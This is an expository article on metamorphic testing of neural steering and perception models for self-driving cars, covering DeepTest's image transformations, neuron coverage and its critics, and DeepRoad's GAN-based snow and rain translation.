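# Metamorphic testing of steering and perception models for autonomous driving

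## How can a steering model be tested when no one can state the one correct angle?

Metamorphic testing is a method for checking software when the tester does not know the correct output. The tester runs a program on an input, changes the input in a specified way, runs the program again, and checks whether the two outputs are related as expected. In tests of autonomous driving, the program is usually a neural network and the input is a photograph of a road. The tester might add rain to the photograph and check that the network still outputs about the same steering angle.

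*Metamorphic Testing* (Chen, Cheung and Yiu, 1998) introduced the method for ordinary programs such as search routines and equation solvers. About twenty years later, two research teams applied it to driving. *DeepTest* (Tian, Jana and colleagues, 2017) altered road images with filters and simple geometric changes. *DeepRoad* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2018) made its altered images with a generative adversarial network (GAN), an image generator trained against a second network that is trained to tell generated images from real ones. Both teams tested networks from a public competition, and each reported thousands of errors.

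### The oracle problem

Every software test needs some way of judging the output. *The Oracle Problem in Software Testing*, by Barr, Harman and colleagues, defines a test oracle as a procedure that distinguishes a system's correct behavior from incorrect behavior, and traces the term to work by William Howden in 1978. For a program that adds up invoices, the oracle is a pocket calculator. Many other programs have no available oracle, which is known as the oracle problem. Barr and colleagues regard it as a bottleneck in automated testing because computers have become good at generating test inputs, but a generated input is of little use until somebody knows the correct output.

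Most of the usual ways to test software without knowing the correct output fail for a steering network. A written specification would be enough, but Tian and colleagues argue that writing one for a self-driving car essentially means recreating the logic of a human driver. A program crash reveals a fault in ordinary software, but a network that steers a car into a ditch still returns a number as usual. Testers can sometimes check a program against a second, independently written one. An earlier tool, DeepXplore, did roughly this for driving by searching for images on which several networks disagree, but it needs several comparable networks and misses any mistake they all share.

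The remaining reference is a human driver. A computer logs the steering angle for each frame from a dashboard camera while a person drives, and the tester later compares the network's angles with the logged ones. This comparison is informative when averaged over thousands of frames, but much weaker for judging a single frame, because a car can safely take the same bend along slightly different lines. Tian and colleagues note that an image usually has no single correct angle. The log also includes the driver's own wavering. Ul Haq, Shin and colleagues (2021), in *Can Offline Testing of Deep Neural Networks Replace Their Online Testing?*, plotted the angles from one such test drive and treated only the larger values, above about 3 degrees, as real curves. They attributed the smaller fluctuations to the natural behavior of a person holding a wheel, even on a straight road. The comparison would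 therefore count an error against a network that steered perfectly straight there.

The logged angle also exists only for the drive that somebody recorded. To find out how the network behaves in fog, the tester needs someone to drive a car in fog and record it, then do the same in snow, at dusk and in each combination of these conditions. Tian and colleagues call this prohibitively expensive as the number of conditions grows. Ul Haq and colleagues add that roads, driving habits and infrastructure differ between countries and seasons, so even an expensive set of recordings covers little of what a car may meet.

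The lack of a known correct answer is an acute problem for testing steering models, but it affects other software too. In 1982 the computer scientist E. Weyuker described "non-testable" programs, which people write to find an answer they don't already have. *Machine Learning Testing* (Zhang, Harman and colleagues, 2019) reports that learned systems are sometimes called non-testable too. *AutoMT* (2025), which presents a framework for generating driving tests with language models, still describes the problem as a major challenge because nobody can list the right outcome for every traffic situation. *Collaborative Multi-Agent Testing for Emergent Failure Discovery in Autonomous Driving Systems* (2026) calls it a major bottleneck, especially where complete labels are missing.

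### Metamorphic relations

The DeepRoad paper illustrates metamorphic testing with the sine function. Suppose a programmer has written a sine routine and has one trusted test, sin(π/2) = 1. Trigonometric identities provide more tests. Since sin(−x) = −sin(x), the routine should return −1 for −π/2, and since sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), it should return 1 for 5π/2. The identities also help when the correct answer is unknown. A tester who does not know sin(0.73) can still run the routine on 0.73 and −0.73 and check that the results differ only in sign.

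A fact of this kind is a metamorphic relation, a rule saying how the output should change, or stay the same, when the input changes in a stated way. Zhang and colleagues write it, for a program $p$ and every input $i$, as

$$p(f_I(i)) = f_O(p(i))$$

where $f_I$ is the change to the input and $f_O$ the change the tester expects in the output. In sin(−x) = −sin(x), both functions flip the sign. In sin(x + 2π) = sin(x), $f_I$ adds 2π and $f_O$ does nothing. When $f_O$ does nothing the output should be invariant under the change; when $f_O$ alters the output to match, the output should be equivariant.

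Chen and colleagues started from the fact that testers usually drop a test once the program has passed it, although its input and output may still help to locate faults that the test missed. In one of their examples, a program solves systems of linear equations by Gaussian elimination. A solved system can be reused for an invariance test, because swapping two equations leaves the solution unchanged, and for an equivariance test, because swapping two columns of the coefficient matrix swaps the two matching unknowns. They then give a version of the program with a mistake in the step that selects the pivot, the entry used to eliminate an unknown from the other equations. This version solves one system of three equations correctly, returning (0, 0, 1/3), so substituting those values back into the equations does not reveal the mistake. When the second and third equations are swapped, the program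 reports that no solution exists.

Their example of finding the shortest path through a network of roads or links is closer to steering. On a large map no one can confirm by inspection that a route is the shortest, so there is no practical oracle. But if every road runs both ways, the shortest distance from x to y must equal the shortest distance from y to x, and a tester can check that by running the program twice. A relation can also involve more than two runs. If the shortest route from x to y passes through some junction, the shortest distances from x to the junction and from the junction to y must add up to the total.

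For steering, Zhang and colleagues use the invariant form:

$$DNN(\tau(i)) = DNN(i) \quad \text{for all } i \in I,\ \tau \in T$$

Here $DNN(i)$ is the angle the network predicts for image $i$, $I$ is a stream of recorded road images, and $T$ is a set of transformations such as a change of weather. The function $f_O$ is omitted because it leaves the angle unchanged. The recorded image $i$ is called the seed image, and the altered image $\tau(i)$ is called the transformed image. The equality need only hold approximately, as Zhang and colleagues specify, because a network will hardly ever predict exactly the same angle for two different images. In practice, the tester sets a tolerance for the difference between the two predicted angles and counts a violation whenever the difference exceeds it.

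Testers can check this relation without measuring a steering angle in the rain. Adding one rain effect to 5,000 frames from a sunny drive produces 5,000 rain tests and takes some computing time.

A metamorphic relation gives the tester only a partial oracle. In the terms of Barr and colleagues, an oracle is sound if everything it accepts is correct, and complete if it accepts everything that is correct. The sine relation is complete, because a correct routine always obeys it. It is not sound, because a routine that returns 0.5 for 0.73 and −0.5 for −0.73 passes, although the sine of 0.73 is about 0.67. Similarly, a network that steers straight ahead for every image would pass every invariance test, even though it would fail to follow a bend. Metamorphic tests of a steering model therefore make sense only alongside an ordinary measure of accuracy.

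The steering relation may also be incomplete. Unlike the textbook relation sin(−x) = −sin(x), which is a theorem, the claim that rain should not change the steering angle is a judgment about driving. The test also depends on how well software renders the rain. If the judgment or the image is wrong, the result is a false positive, a violation in which the model's output was in fact acceptable. People have mostly worked out such relations by hand, which Barr and colleagues identify as the biggest obstacle to metamorphic testing. *AutoMT* instead uses language models to extract them from traffic rules.

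### What a steering model takes in and puts out

A steering model is an end-to-end neural network, trained to go straight from camera image to driving command. Engineers can instead use a network only to label what is in the image and leave separate control software to decide what the car does. A steering model takes in one or more frames from a forward-facing camera, as arrays of pixel values, and outputs a single number, the steering angle. NVIDIA's DAVE-2, from 2016, steered a real car this way with one front camera. The models in the DeepTest and DeepRoad experiments predict only the angle, so those experiments don't test braking or acceleration.

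The network learns from images paired with the steering angles logged from a human driver. Training adjusts its weights until its predictions are close to those angles on average. Most steering models use a convolutional neural network (CNN), which slides small filters across the image and responds to edges in its early layers and to larger shapes, such as other cars, in its later ones. Some add a long short-term memory (LSTM) network, which carries information forward from earlier frames.

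Offline testing runs such a model on recorded images and saves the predicted angles, which don't affect the images that follow. In closed-loop testing, the predicted angle steers a simulated or real car and so affects what the camera records next. The relation above compares predictions made offline.

### The Udacity challenge

Udacity, an online education company, ran several competitions as part of a project to build an open-source self-driving car. Challenge 2, in 2016, was to predict the steering angle from camera images. Ul Haq and colleagues count 33,808 training images and 5,614 test images, taken from two separate videos at 20 frames per second. That is about 28 minutes of driving for training and less than five minutes for testing. Oinar and Kim (2022), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction*, count 101,397 training frames because they include the left, center and right cameras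 separately.

The label on each image is the human driver's angle, recorded as a value between −1 and 1. Ul Haq and colleagues could not find the unit documented. They saw only sunny scenes in the test images, and Zhang and colleagues list both the training and test drives as sunny. Oinar and Kim mention varied weather, but the other two accounts are more specific and agree with each other. A high place in the contest is therefore not evidence that a model steers well in rain or snow.

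Udacity ranked the entries by root mean squared error (RMSE):

$$RMSE = \sqrt{\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}(\theta_i - \hat{\theta}_i)^2}$$

where $\theta_i$ is the driver's angle for image $i$ and $\hat{\theta}_i$ the prediction. Because of the squaring, one large miss costs more than several small ones that add up to the same amount. A team called Komanda won with 0.0512 on the private part of the test data, and Rambo came second with 0.056. When Oinar and Kim trained the DAVE-2 design on the same task they got 0.1327, so the leading entries were a good deal better than the standard network of the day. They were not out of reach, though: Du, Guo and Simpson (2019), in *Self-Driving Car Steering Angle Prediction Based on Image Recognition*, built two models that would both have made the top ten.

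DeepTest and DeepRoad between them tested five models from the Udacity project. The neuron counts in the table come from Tian and colleagues.

| Model | Network | Input | Neurons | Standing in Challenge 2 | Tested with |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rambo | Three CNNs joined in a final layer | Differences between three consecutive frames | 18,899 | 2nd | DeepTest |
| Chauffeur | CNN followed by an LSTM | Features of the previous 100 frames | 1,940 | 3rd | DeepTest, DeepRoad |
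| Epoch | One CNN | Single frames | 2,500 | 6th | DeepTest (retrained) |
| Autumn | CNN | Optical flow | – | No score on the final leaderboard | DeepRoad |
| Rwightman | Unpublished | Unpublished | – | Below Chauffeur | DeepRoad |

These are small models from 2016, which Zhang and colleagues themselves called "quite simple", and they are far from the driving systems of 2026.

The models' inputs differ in ways that matter for the tests. Before running its CNN, Autumn computes optical flow, the apparent motion of surfaces and edges from one frame to the next. Rambo works on differences between frames. An effect that changes between frames, such as shifting rain streaks, could therefore appear as movement of the scene in either model's input. Chauffeur uses 100 frames covering five seconds of driving, so altering one changes only a small part of what its LSTM receives. Rwightman is usable only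 because metamorphic tests require nothing beyond a model's outputs.

The team behind Epoch had not released the trained network, so Tian and colleagues trained their own copy from the team's instructions. Its error was 0.10, compared with the 0.08 the team had reported. According to Oinar and Kim, the original team had trained on images with small rotations and random changes of brightness, both of which DeepTest also applies as tests.

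Results from ready-made networks were also hard to reproduce. Ul Haq and colleagues ran the published Chauffeur model on the Udacity test images and measured an RMSE of 0.092, compared with 0.058 on the leaderboard. They suspect differences between versions of Python and its libraries. The DeepTest paper also probably mislabels the reported errors of Chauffeur and Rambo. It lists both as mean squared errors (MSE) of 0.06, but their leaderboard RMSE values, 0.058 and 0.056, both round to 0.06. The MSE would be the square of the RMSE, about 0.003.

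## How does DeepTest alter road images and choose which to keep?

In DeepTest, Tian and colleagues alter road images with nine ordinary photo-editing transformations: changes in brightness and contrast, translation, scaling, horizontal shear, rotation, blur, fog and rain. Most have adjustable settings, and testers can combine them, so there are far too many possible images to test. When DeepTest combines transformations, it therefore keeps an image only if the image activates neurons in the steering model that no earlier image activated.

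### The nine transformations

A digital photograph is a grid of pixels. Each pixel has a position (x, y), counted from the top left corner, and a value from 0 to 255 for each color. DeepTest brightens an image by adding a constant β to every value and raises the contrast by multiplying every value by a constant α.

Translation, scaling, shear and rotation move the pixels instead. All four are affine transformations, which keep straight lines straight, and each has a matrix $M$ that turns an old position into a new one:

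$$\begin{bmatrix} x' \\ y' \end{bmatrix} = M \begin{bmatrix} x \\ y \\ 1 \end{bmatrix}$$

The matrices for translation, scaling, horizontal shear and rotation by an angle $q$ are, in that order:

$$\begin{bmatrix} 1 & 0 & t_x \\ 0 & 1 & t_y \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} s_x & 0 & 0 \\ 0 & s_y & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} 1 & s_x & 0 \\ 0 & 1 & 0 \end{bmatrix} \quad \begin{bmatrix} \cos q & -\sin q & 0 \\ \sin q & \cos q & 0 \end{bmatrix}$$

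Blurring mixes each pixel's value with those of its neighbors. An averaging filter weights all the neighbors equally and a Gaussian filter favors the nearest ones. A median filter takes the middle value, and a bilateral filter favors neighbors of similar color, which keeps edges sharper.

The table lists the settings that Tian and colleagues tried and shows how one setting changes an example pixel. The pixel is gray asphalt at (100, 50) with the value 90, right beside a white lane line whose pixels have the value 210.

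| Transformation | Settings tried | Effect on the example pixel |
|---|---|---|
| Brightness | β from 10 to 100, in steps of 10 | β = 100: value rises to 190 |
| Contrast | α from 1.2 to 3.0, in steps of 0.2 | α = 3: value would be 270, capped at 255 |
| Translation | 10 to 100 pixels along both axes, in steps of 10 | 50 pixels: moves to (150, 100) |
| Scaling | Factor 1.5 to 6, in steps of 0.5 | Factor 1.5: moves to (150, 75) |
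| Shear | Factor −1.0 to −0.1, in steps of 0.1 | Factor −0.5: moves to (75, 50) |
| Rotation | 3 to 30 degrees, in steps of 3 | 30 degrees: moves to about (62, 93) |
| Blur | Ten filters, including averages over 3×3 to 6×6 pixels | 3×3 average with three line pixels: value rises to 130 |

Some of these settings are severe. At a contrast factor of 3, every pixel value of 85 or more becomes 255, so the asphalt and the lane line both turn pure white and the line disappears. A car also probably should not steer the same way after its camera image is rotated by 30 degrees.

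Tian and colleagues simulated fog and rain by layering several Adobe Photoshop filters, citing online tutorials for photographers. They list no settings for either effect and leave both out of the coverage experiments described below.

### Neuron coverage

Testers of ordinary software often measure code coverage, the share of a program's lines or branches that a set of tests has executed. This tells them little about a neural network, which runs the same arithmetic on every image. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage as a replacement:

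$$\text{Neuron coverage} = \frac{|\text{activated neurons}|}{|\text{total neurons}|}$$

A neuron counts as activated if its output exceeds a threshold on at least one image in the set. Pei and colleagues ran three networks on the 10,000 test images of MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, and found that coverage, the share of neurons activated, was only 57.7%, 76.4% and 83.6%.

Tian and colleagues set the activation threshold at 0.2, after scaling each output relative to the rest of its layer. In a convolutional layer, each filter produces a feature map, which is a grid with one number for each place in the image. They count each filter as one neuron and average its feature map. If a 3×3 map contains 0.9 in one cell and 0 in the other eight, the average is 0.1 and the neuron counts as inactive. A filter could therefore respond strongly to a single stretch of lane line and still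 add nothing to coverage. In an LSTM, they count each neuron as a separate neuron at every time step.

The activation threshold largely determines neuron coverage. In *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020) found that a version of the DAVE-2 steering network, run on unaltered images, had 78% coverage at a threshold of 0, 13% at 0.2 and under 1% at 0.75. Coverage figures are comparable only when they use the same threshold and the same rule for counting neurons.

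### The search for images that raise coverage

DeepTest combines transformations by a greedy search, which accepts any immediate gain in coverage and doesn't plan ahead. It works as follows:

1. Put all the seed images on a stack and take the top one.
2. Choose two transformations and a random setting for each. If some transformations have recently raised coverage for this image, take the first of the two from that list; otherwise choose both at random.
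3. Apply both transformations and run the network on the result.
4. If the result activates a new neuron, save it as a test, add it to the stack and put both transformations on the list. If not, count a failed try.
5. After a fixed number of failed tries, take the next image from the stack. Stop when the stack is empty.

DeepTest puts saved images back on the stack and later transforms them again. An image can go through many rounds of changes, and the algorithm does not limit how far it can drift from its seed image.

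The team's public code, ARiSE-Lab's *DeepTest*, differs from this description, at least in the script for Chauffeur. The script applies the first of the two transformations but then overwrites the result, so only the second takes effect. It uses the list of successful transformations only to choose the first one, so the list has no effect either. In effect, the script applies one random transformation at a time and keeps the image if coverage rises, with ten tries per image. It also uses an activation threshold of 0.1 for the CNN instead of 0.2, and different ranges of settings. Its 100 seed images are every tenth frame from one stretch of a single recording, or about 50 seconds of driving at 20 frames per second. Tian and colleagues may have used another version for their published figures.

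### How much coverage rose

Tian and colleagues first tested the transformations one at a time. They applied the seven other than fog and rain, each at ten settings, to 1,000 images, which gave 70,000 transformed images. For Chauffeur's CNN, a rotated image typically activated 134% more neurons than its seed image. The increase was 113% for shear, 99% for translation, 80% for contrast, 67% for brightness and 28% for blur. Coverage rose most under three geometric changes, which also leave the correct steering angle least certain. For Chauffeur's LSTM, the typical gain was at most two neurons.

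Scaling added less than 1% for Chauffeur's CNN but 93% for Epoch, apparently because the two models preprocess images differently. The released code enlarges the entire picture without cropping it. Chauffeur's preprocessing then shrinks every picture to 320 by 240 pixels, which almost exactly undoes the enlargement, so the network receives nearly the same image as before. Epoch's preprocessing cuts off the top 200 rows before resizing, so its network receives a different part of the scene when the picture is enlarged.

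Next, the team measured the combined coverage of each of three sets: 100 seed images, 7,000 images made by applying a single transformation to a seed image, and the images that the guided search kept.

| Network | Neurons | Seed images | 7,000 transformed images | Guided search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chauffeur (CNN) | 1,427 | 46% | 75% | 88% |
| Epoch | 2,500 | 25% | 41% | 51% |
| Rambo, first CNN | 1,625 | 44% | 57% | 64% |
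| Rambo, second CNN | 3,801 | 30% | 58% | 70% |
| Rambo, third CNN | 13,473 | 97% | 97% | 98% |

The guided search reached higher coverage with far fewer images, keeping only 254 for Chauffeur, 221 for Epoch and 864 for Rambo. But those counts exclude the images it generated and discarded. The comparison also doesn't isolate the effect of guidance, because the guided images could combine many changes, while each of the 7,000 had only one. A fair test would have compared the guided search with combining the same number of changes at random.

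Tian and colleagues put the gain over the seed images at around 100%. The five increases are 90%, 104%, 47%, 134% and 1%, which average 75%. The average is 94% without Rambo's third CNN, which had almost no room to improve.

Combining transformations more systematically also raises coverage. In *Evaluation of T-Way Testing of DNNs in Autonomous Driving Systems*, Chandrasekaran, Patel and colleagues (2021) first decided which transformations gave a valid picture for each seed image, then generated test images so that every pair of settings appeared at least once. They compared this method with applying transformations as in the 7,000-image experiment, using equal numbers of images. Their method covered more neurons for 18 of 19 seed images on Rambo and all 19 on Chauffeur, although the difference was marginal for three of the Chauffeur images. They left out DeepTest's guided search because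 it does not guarantee valid images, which makes its coverage figures hard to interpret.

### Does coverage track steering?

DeepTest's search relies on the assumption that a network behaves similarly on images that produce similar neuron coverage. To test the link between coverage and behavior, Tian and colleagues computed Spearman's rank correlation between neuron coverage and predicted steering angle across images. This is 1 if the angle always rises with coverage, −1 if it always falls, and near 0 if there is no such trend. The results were −0.11 for Rambo, −0.10 for Chauffeur and 0.78 for Epoch. All three were statistically significant, and the team concluded that coverage is correlated with the diversity of inputs and outputs.

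Only the result for Epoch strongly supports this. With thousands of images, even a very weak correlation can be statistically significant. The squared correlations show that for Rambo, an image's rank in coverage accounts for about 1% of the variation in its rank by steering angle, compared with about 61% for Epoch. The team also compared coverage between left and right turns, and found negligible differences for Chauffeur and Rambo and a small one for Epoch. That small difference is hard to reconcile with Epoch's correlation of 0.78 if the angles in that calculation kept their signs.

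Even a strong correlation would not justify the search, because the correlation uses the number of neurons each image activates on its own, while the search maximizes the number that all the images activate together. Ten images of the same bend might each activate 60% of the neurons, but if they activate the same ones, their combined coverage is still only 60%. Justifying the search would require showing that sets of images with higher combined coverage lead to more varied steering.

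Harel-Canada and colleagues came closer to testing this. They measured how evenly a network's predictions were spread over the possible outputs as the coverage of a set of images rose, dividing steering angles into 2-degree intervals. Across eight networks, two ways of generating images and four thresholds, only 3 of 64 correlations were strongly positive (0.7 or higher), and none of the three came from a driving model. In a separate experiment, they altered a balanced set of handwritten digits until coverage rose by about 40%. The network then classified 45% of the images as an 8.

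They explain this with an example in which one neuron responds to vehicles and another to stop signs. A picture with both a car and a stop sign covers both neurons, so adding a picture with only one of them does not increase coverage, even though the self-driving car may need to behave differently there. A network with $n$ neurons has $2^n$ possible patterns of active and inactive neurons, and neuron coverage does not distinguish between most of them.

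### Does coverage find faults?

Testers mostly want to know whether raising coverage exposes more mistakes. To test this, Harel-Canada and colleagues built 2,095 test sets of 100 images each for their eight networks, two of which were versions of DAVE-2. They used adversarial attacks, which make small, calculated changes to the pixels until the network makes a mistake, and added a term that rewards spreading activation across more neurons. By adjusting the weight of that term, they could produce sets with higher or lower coverage and count the errors in each.

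Only 2 of the 64 correlations between coverage and errors were strongly positive, and both came from one small network for handwritten digits. For the two driving models, the correlations ranged from −0.45 to 0.30, so sets with higher coverage did not reliably contain more errors.

Part of this result may come from the way they made the images. They used the same small pixel changes to raise coverage and to make the attacks succeed. As they raised the weight on coverage from zero to its maximum, the average success rate of the attacks fell from 65% to 35%. DeepTest's rain and rotations are not adversarial attacks, and raising coverage with them need not involve the same trade-off.

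However, Harel-Canada and colleagues also ran DeepTest's public code and found no strong positive correlation between coverage and errors there either. Many of the images generated by DeepTest and DeepXplore were completely white but kept the original scene's steering angle as their label. No driver could choose an angle from such an image, so a violation on it is not evidence about the model. Repeated transformations are a likely cause. The released Chauffeur script allows contrast factors up to 1.9, and applying that factor three times raises every pixel value above 37 to the maximum of 255.

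Their own coverage-raising images also tended to look less natural. They measured this with the Fréchet inception distance, which uses a trained image network to compare two sets of pictures and is higher when the sets look less alike. At a threshold of 0.2, the correlations between coverage and this distance for the driving models were 0.97 and 0.78 with one of the two attacks, but −0.22 and 0.50 with the other. The effect therefore depends on how the images are made.

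Guided tests may find errors for reasons other than the guidance. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that the faults attributed to high coverage more likely come from searching for adversarial inputs. The same doubt applies to DeepTest, because combining random distortions of road images will produce some bad predictions with or without coverage guidance. Tian and colleagues found violations among the guided images, but they did not compare coverage or violations between equal numbers of guided and unguided images.

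Most of the other evidence comes from image classifiers and supports the same conclusion. Dong, Zhang and colleagues (2019) reported limited correlation between coverage and robustness. Yang and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks*, replicated earlier experiments and found that models did not improve as coverage rose. Methods that follow the network's gradients, which show how each pixel affects the output, found more failures than methods guided by coverage. For driving, Toohey, Raunak and Binkley (2021) studied how realistic transformations affect a trained network's neuron coverage and output, but still described the value of coverage for finding failures as a hypothesis.

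In 2023, Yuan and colleagues tried to improve the measure with neural coverage (NLC), which has no threshold and instead measures how widely the neurons' outputs vary and how they vary together. Kim, Humbatova and colleagues (2026), in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"*, point out that adding tests can lower NLC. If two images give a neuron the outputs 10 and −10, the variance is 100; adding two images with outputs 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5. Yuan and colleagues avoid such drops by ignoring any image that does not raise the score, but the score then depends on the order of the images. When Kim and colleagues shuffled the same test set 20 times, the lowest score was up to 10.42% below the highest. DeepTest's simpler count has neither problem, because a neuron stays counted once it has passed the threshold.

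Kim and colleagues distinguish coverage from the ability to reveal faults, without rejecting coverage altogether. A test set of only unusual cases may expose many errors while covering little of the network, and a broad set of ordinary cases may cover much of it without exposing any. The researchers note that nearly all studies of coverage have used adversarial examples as the faults. They recommend testing coverage on real mistakes made by developers or on faults planted in the network, though no comprehensive benchmark of real faults exists yet.

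## How does DeepRoad turn a sunny road into a snowy one, and what do newer generators add?

Slightly unnatural rainy test images are harder to spot and throw out than completely white ones. To try to avoid them, DeepRoad replaced DeepTest's photo filters with a neural network trained on videos of real snow and rain. Newer methods use diffusion models, which can edit an image according to a written instruction, and world models, which can generate an entire drive.

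### The complaint about DeepTest's fog and rain

Zhang and colleagues object that DeepTest's fog looks like a dimmed picture mixed with a smoke effect that ignores distance. Real fog hides distant objects more than near ones. In the usual optical model, the share of an object's light that gets through fog to a camera is $e^{-\beta d}$, where $d$ is the distance and $\beta$ is the density of the fog. If $\beta$ is 0.03 per meter, 74% of the light arrives from a lane line 10 meters ahead, but only 5% from a bend 100 meters ahead. A filter that ignores distance can leave the bend visible while obscuring the lane line. A steering model might therefore fail the test but cope with real fog, or pass the test but fail in real fog.

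DeepTest draws rain as lines over the picture, but real rain also wets the camera or windshield and blurs the view. Zhang and colleagues, who developed DeepRoad, also criticize the black areas that DeepTest leaves at the edge of a shifted image, and add in their preprint that a car's camera rarely records a scene distorted by an affine transformation. Simple filters can't produce snow, because it changes the texture of the road and roadside trees. The DeepRoad team concludes that a violation on one of DeepTest's images could come from a flaw in the steering model or in the test.

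### How UNIT translates an image

DeepRoad makes its images with UNIT, a translation system from NVIDIA. Liu, Breuel and Kautz (2017), in *Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation Networks*, built it from six neural networks, three for each kind of image. For sun and snow, they are:

- two encoders, $E_1$ for sunny images and $E_2$ for snowy ones, which turn an image into a latent code, an array of numbers that describes the scene;
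- two generators, $G_1$ and $G_2$, which turn a latent code back into a sunny or a snowy image;
- two discriminators, $D_1$ and $D_2$, which estimate whether a sunny or snowy image is a real photograph.

UNIT depends on the assumption that a sunny photograph and a snowy photograph of the same scene have the same latent code. Liu and colleagues illustrate this with sun and rain. The code might stand for a car in front and trees behind. The early layers of a generator work out which pixels the car and trees occupy, and its last layers color the trees bright green for sun or dark green for rain. If the assumption holds, translating a sunny image $x_1$ into snow takes one encoder and the other generator:

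$$x_{1 \to 2} = G_2(E_1(x_1))$$

Training adjusts all six networks together, using three kinds of loss. The reconstruction loss measures the pixel difference between an image and its decoded version, for example $x_1$ and $G_1(E_1(x_1))$. UNIT adds random noise to the code before decoding, and a small extra term keeps the codes close to a standard normal distribution. An encoder and generator trained this way form a variational autoencoder.

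The adversarial loss makes the translations look like real photographs of snow. For the snowy side it is

$$\mathcal{L}_{GAN_2} = \lambda_0 \left( \mathbb{E}[\log D_2(x_2)] + \mathbb{E}[\log(1 - D_2(G_2(z_1)))] \right)$$

where $x_2$ is a real snowy photograph, $z_1$ is the code of a sunny one and $\lambda_0$ sets the weight of this loss. Training $D_2$ raises the value by making it better at telling the two apart. Training $E_1$ and $G_2$ lowers it by making the translations harder to detect.

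The cycle-consistency loss compares a sunny image with the result of translating it to snow and back:

$$x_1 \approx G_1(E_2(G_2(E_1(x_1))))$$

If the translation to snow erased the road, the return translation would have trouble restoring it, and the loss would be high. Liu and colleagues weighted the pixel differences in the reconstruction and cycle losses at 100 and the adversarial loss at 10.

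### Why unpaired images are enough

UNIT needs only a collection of sunny images and a separate collection of snowy ones, from any roads. It does not need pairs of photographs that show the same road from the same position in both sun and snow. Such pairs hardly exist for a moving car in traffic.

Two separate collections do not determine which snowy image belongs to which sunny one. Suppose each collection contains equal numbers of left and right bends. A generator could turn every sunny left bend into a snowy right bend, and every right bend into a left one. Its output would look exactly like the real snow collection, so the discriminator could not detect the swap. The cycle-consistency loss would not detect it either if the return translation swapped the bends back. The swap would invalidate a steering test, because the metamorphic relation requires the same steering angle for both images.

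UNIT discourages such mismatches by making the two encoders share the weights of their last layers and the two generators share the weights of their first layers, so the same layers handle the general content of the scene in both kinds of weather. Liu and colleagues acknowledge that sharing weights does not guarantee a common code by itself, so they also rely on adversarial training. The convolutional layers help too. Each part of the output depends mostly on the matching part of the input, so the network could much more easily widen a road slightly or omit an exit than move the road to the other side of the picture.

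Liu and colleagues measured the accuracy of their translations on a task with known answers, turning aerial photographs into street maps. They trained the system on photographs and maps of different places, then counted a translated pixel as correct if its color value was within 16 of the true one. The full system got only 60.0% of the pixels right. Removing weight sharing, which leaves a design called CycleGAN, lowered accuracy to 56.9%, and removing the cycle-consistency loss instead lowered it to 56.8%. Nobody can run the same check on DeepRoad's snow, because no true snowy versions of the Udacity frames exist.

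### One frame from sun to snow

Zhang and colleagues trained UNIT on sunny frames from the Udacity drives and on 1,000 YouTube frames each of heavy snow and hard rain. They list one 29-minute recording for snow and one 69-minute recording for rain, which works out to about one frame every 1.7 seconds for snow and every 4 seconds for rain. They skipped neighboring frames to avoid near-duplicates. Liu and colleagues had used far more images for their own street scenes, 28,915 rainy and 6,044 snowy, from drives on different days and in different cities.

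After training, a sunny frame becomes a snow test as follows:

1. The tester crops and resizes the frame to 320 by 240 pixels.
2. The sunny encoder $E_1$ turns it into a latent code. With the layers that Liu and colleagues describe, this code is a grid of 80 by 60 positions with 512 numbers at each, so it still records where things are.
3. The snowy generator $G_2$ decodes the grid into a new image. The road and trees should stay in place, while the colors and textures come from what the generator learned from the snow video.
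4. The tester compares the steering model's angles for the two frames.

In one published example, the generator darkened the sky, covered the scene with snow and added light on the road in front of the car. The rainy images were less sharp than the sunny ones, which Zhang and colleagues consider realistic.

### What can go wrong

Zhang and colleagues warn that nobody can control what the generator keeps, so cars or trees may be missing from the snowy version. Adversarial training could even encourage this. If the snow video shows little traffic, a snowy image with several cars is less typical of it, so the generator can lower its adversarial loss by removing some cars. The cycle-consistency loss discourages such removals but doesn't guarantee that every object survives.

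The generator also learns differences between the two collections that have nothing to do with weather. The snow video presumably differs from the Udacity drives in its camera, roads and roadside scenery. Because all the snow footage comes from one recording, training cannot separate these differences from the snow, so the transformation is closer to imitating that video than to adding snow. Zhang and colleagues also removed rainy frames that showed windshield wipers because wipers could spoil the generated images, although a camera behind a windshield does see wipers in hard rain.

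The DeepRoad team judged realism by eye. Their preprint describes the generated scenes as hardly distinguishable from real ones, but they did not test this with a group of people. In the published version, they admit that showing readers some examples is not very objective. They considered the Inception Score, an automatic measure of image quality, but cited research that found it unhelpful for comparing generators.

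UNIT translates each frame separately, and none of its losses compares one frame with the next. The texture of the snow on a roadside bank could therefore change from frame to frame, and Autumn's optical flow could register this flicker as motion. Autumn had by far the most violations of the three models tested. Zhang and colleagues suggest that this is because Autumn does not use the history of the drive, but flicker could also explain the violations, and their experiment cannot distinguish between the two explanations.

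UNIT also produces essentially one snowy version of each sunny frame, which Liu and colleagues list as a limitation. *Multimodal Unsupervised Image-to-Image Translation* (2018) introduced a successor, MUNIT, which splits the latent code into a content code shared by both kinds of image and a style code specific to one kind. A tester can keep the content and vary the style to get light snow, heavy snow or snow at dusk from the same frame. A later testing tool, TACTICS, used MUNIT this way to search for the weather most likely to cause errors.

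### DeepRoad's input validator

The published version of DeepRoad adds a tool that the preprint did not have. It is an input validator, intended to run in the car and reject images that differ too much from those the steering model learned from. It works in four steps:

1. Run the training images and the new images through VGGNet, a network already trained to classify photographs, and record the outputs of two of its layers. One layer describes the content of the image, meaning which filters respond and where.
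2. Use the other layer to describe the style. If each row of a matrix $F$ holds one filter's responses across the image, the product $FF^T$ measures how strongly each pair of filters responds in the same places. This captures texture and discards position.
3. Join the two descriptions, which together come to more than 400,000 numbers per image, and reduce them to three with principal component analysis (PCA). PCA finds the directions in which a set of data varies most.
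4. Average the distances from the new image to its 100 nearest training images in this three-dimensional space, and reject the image if the average exceeds a threshold.

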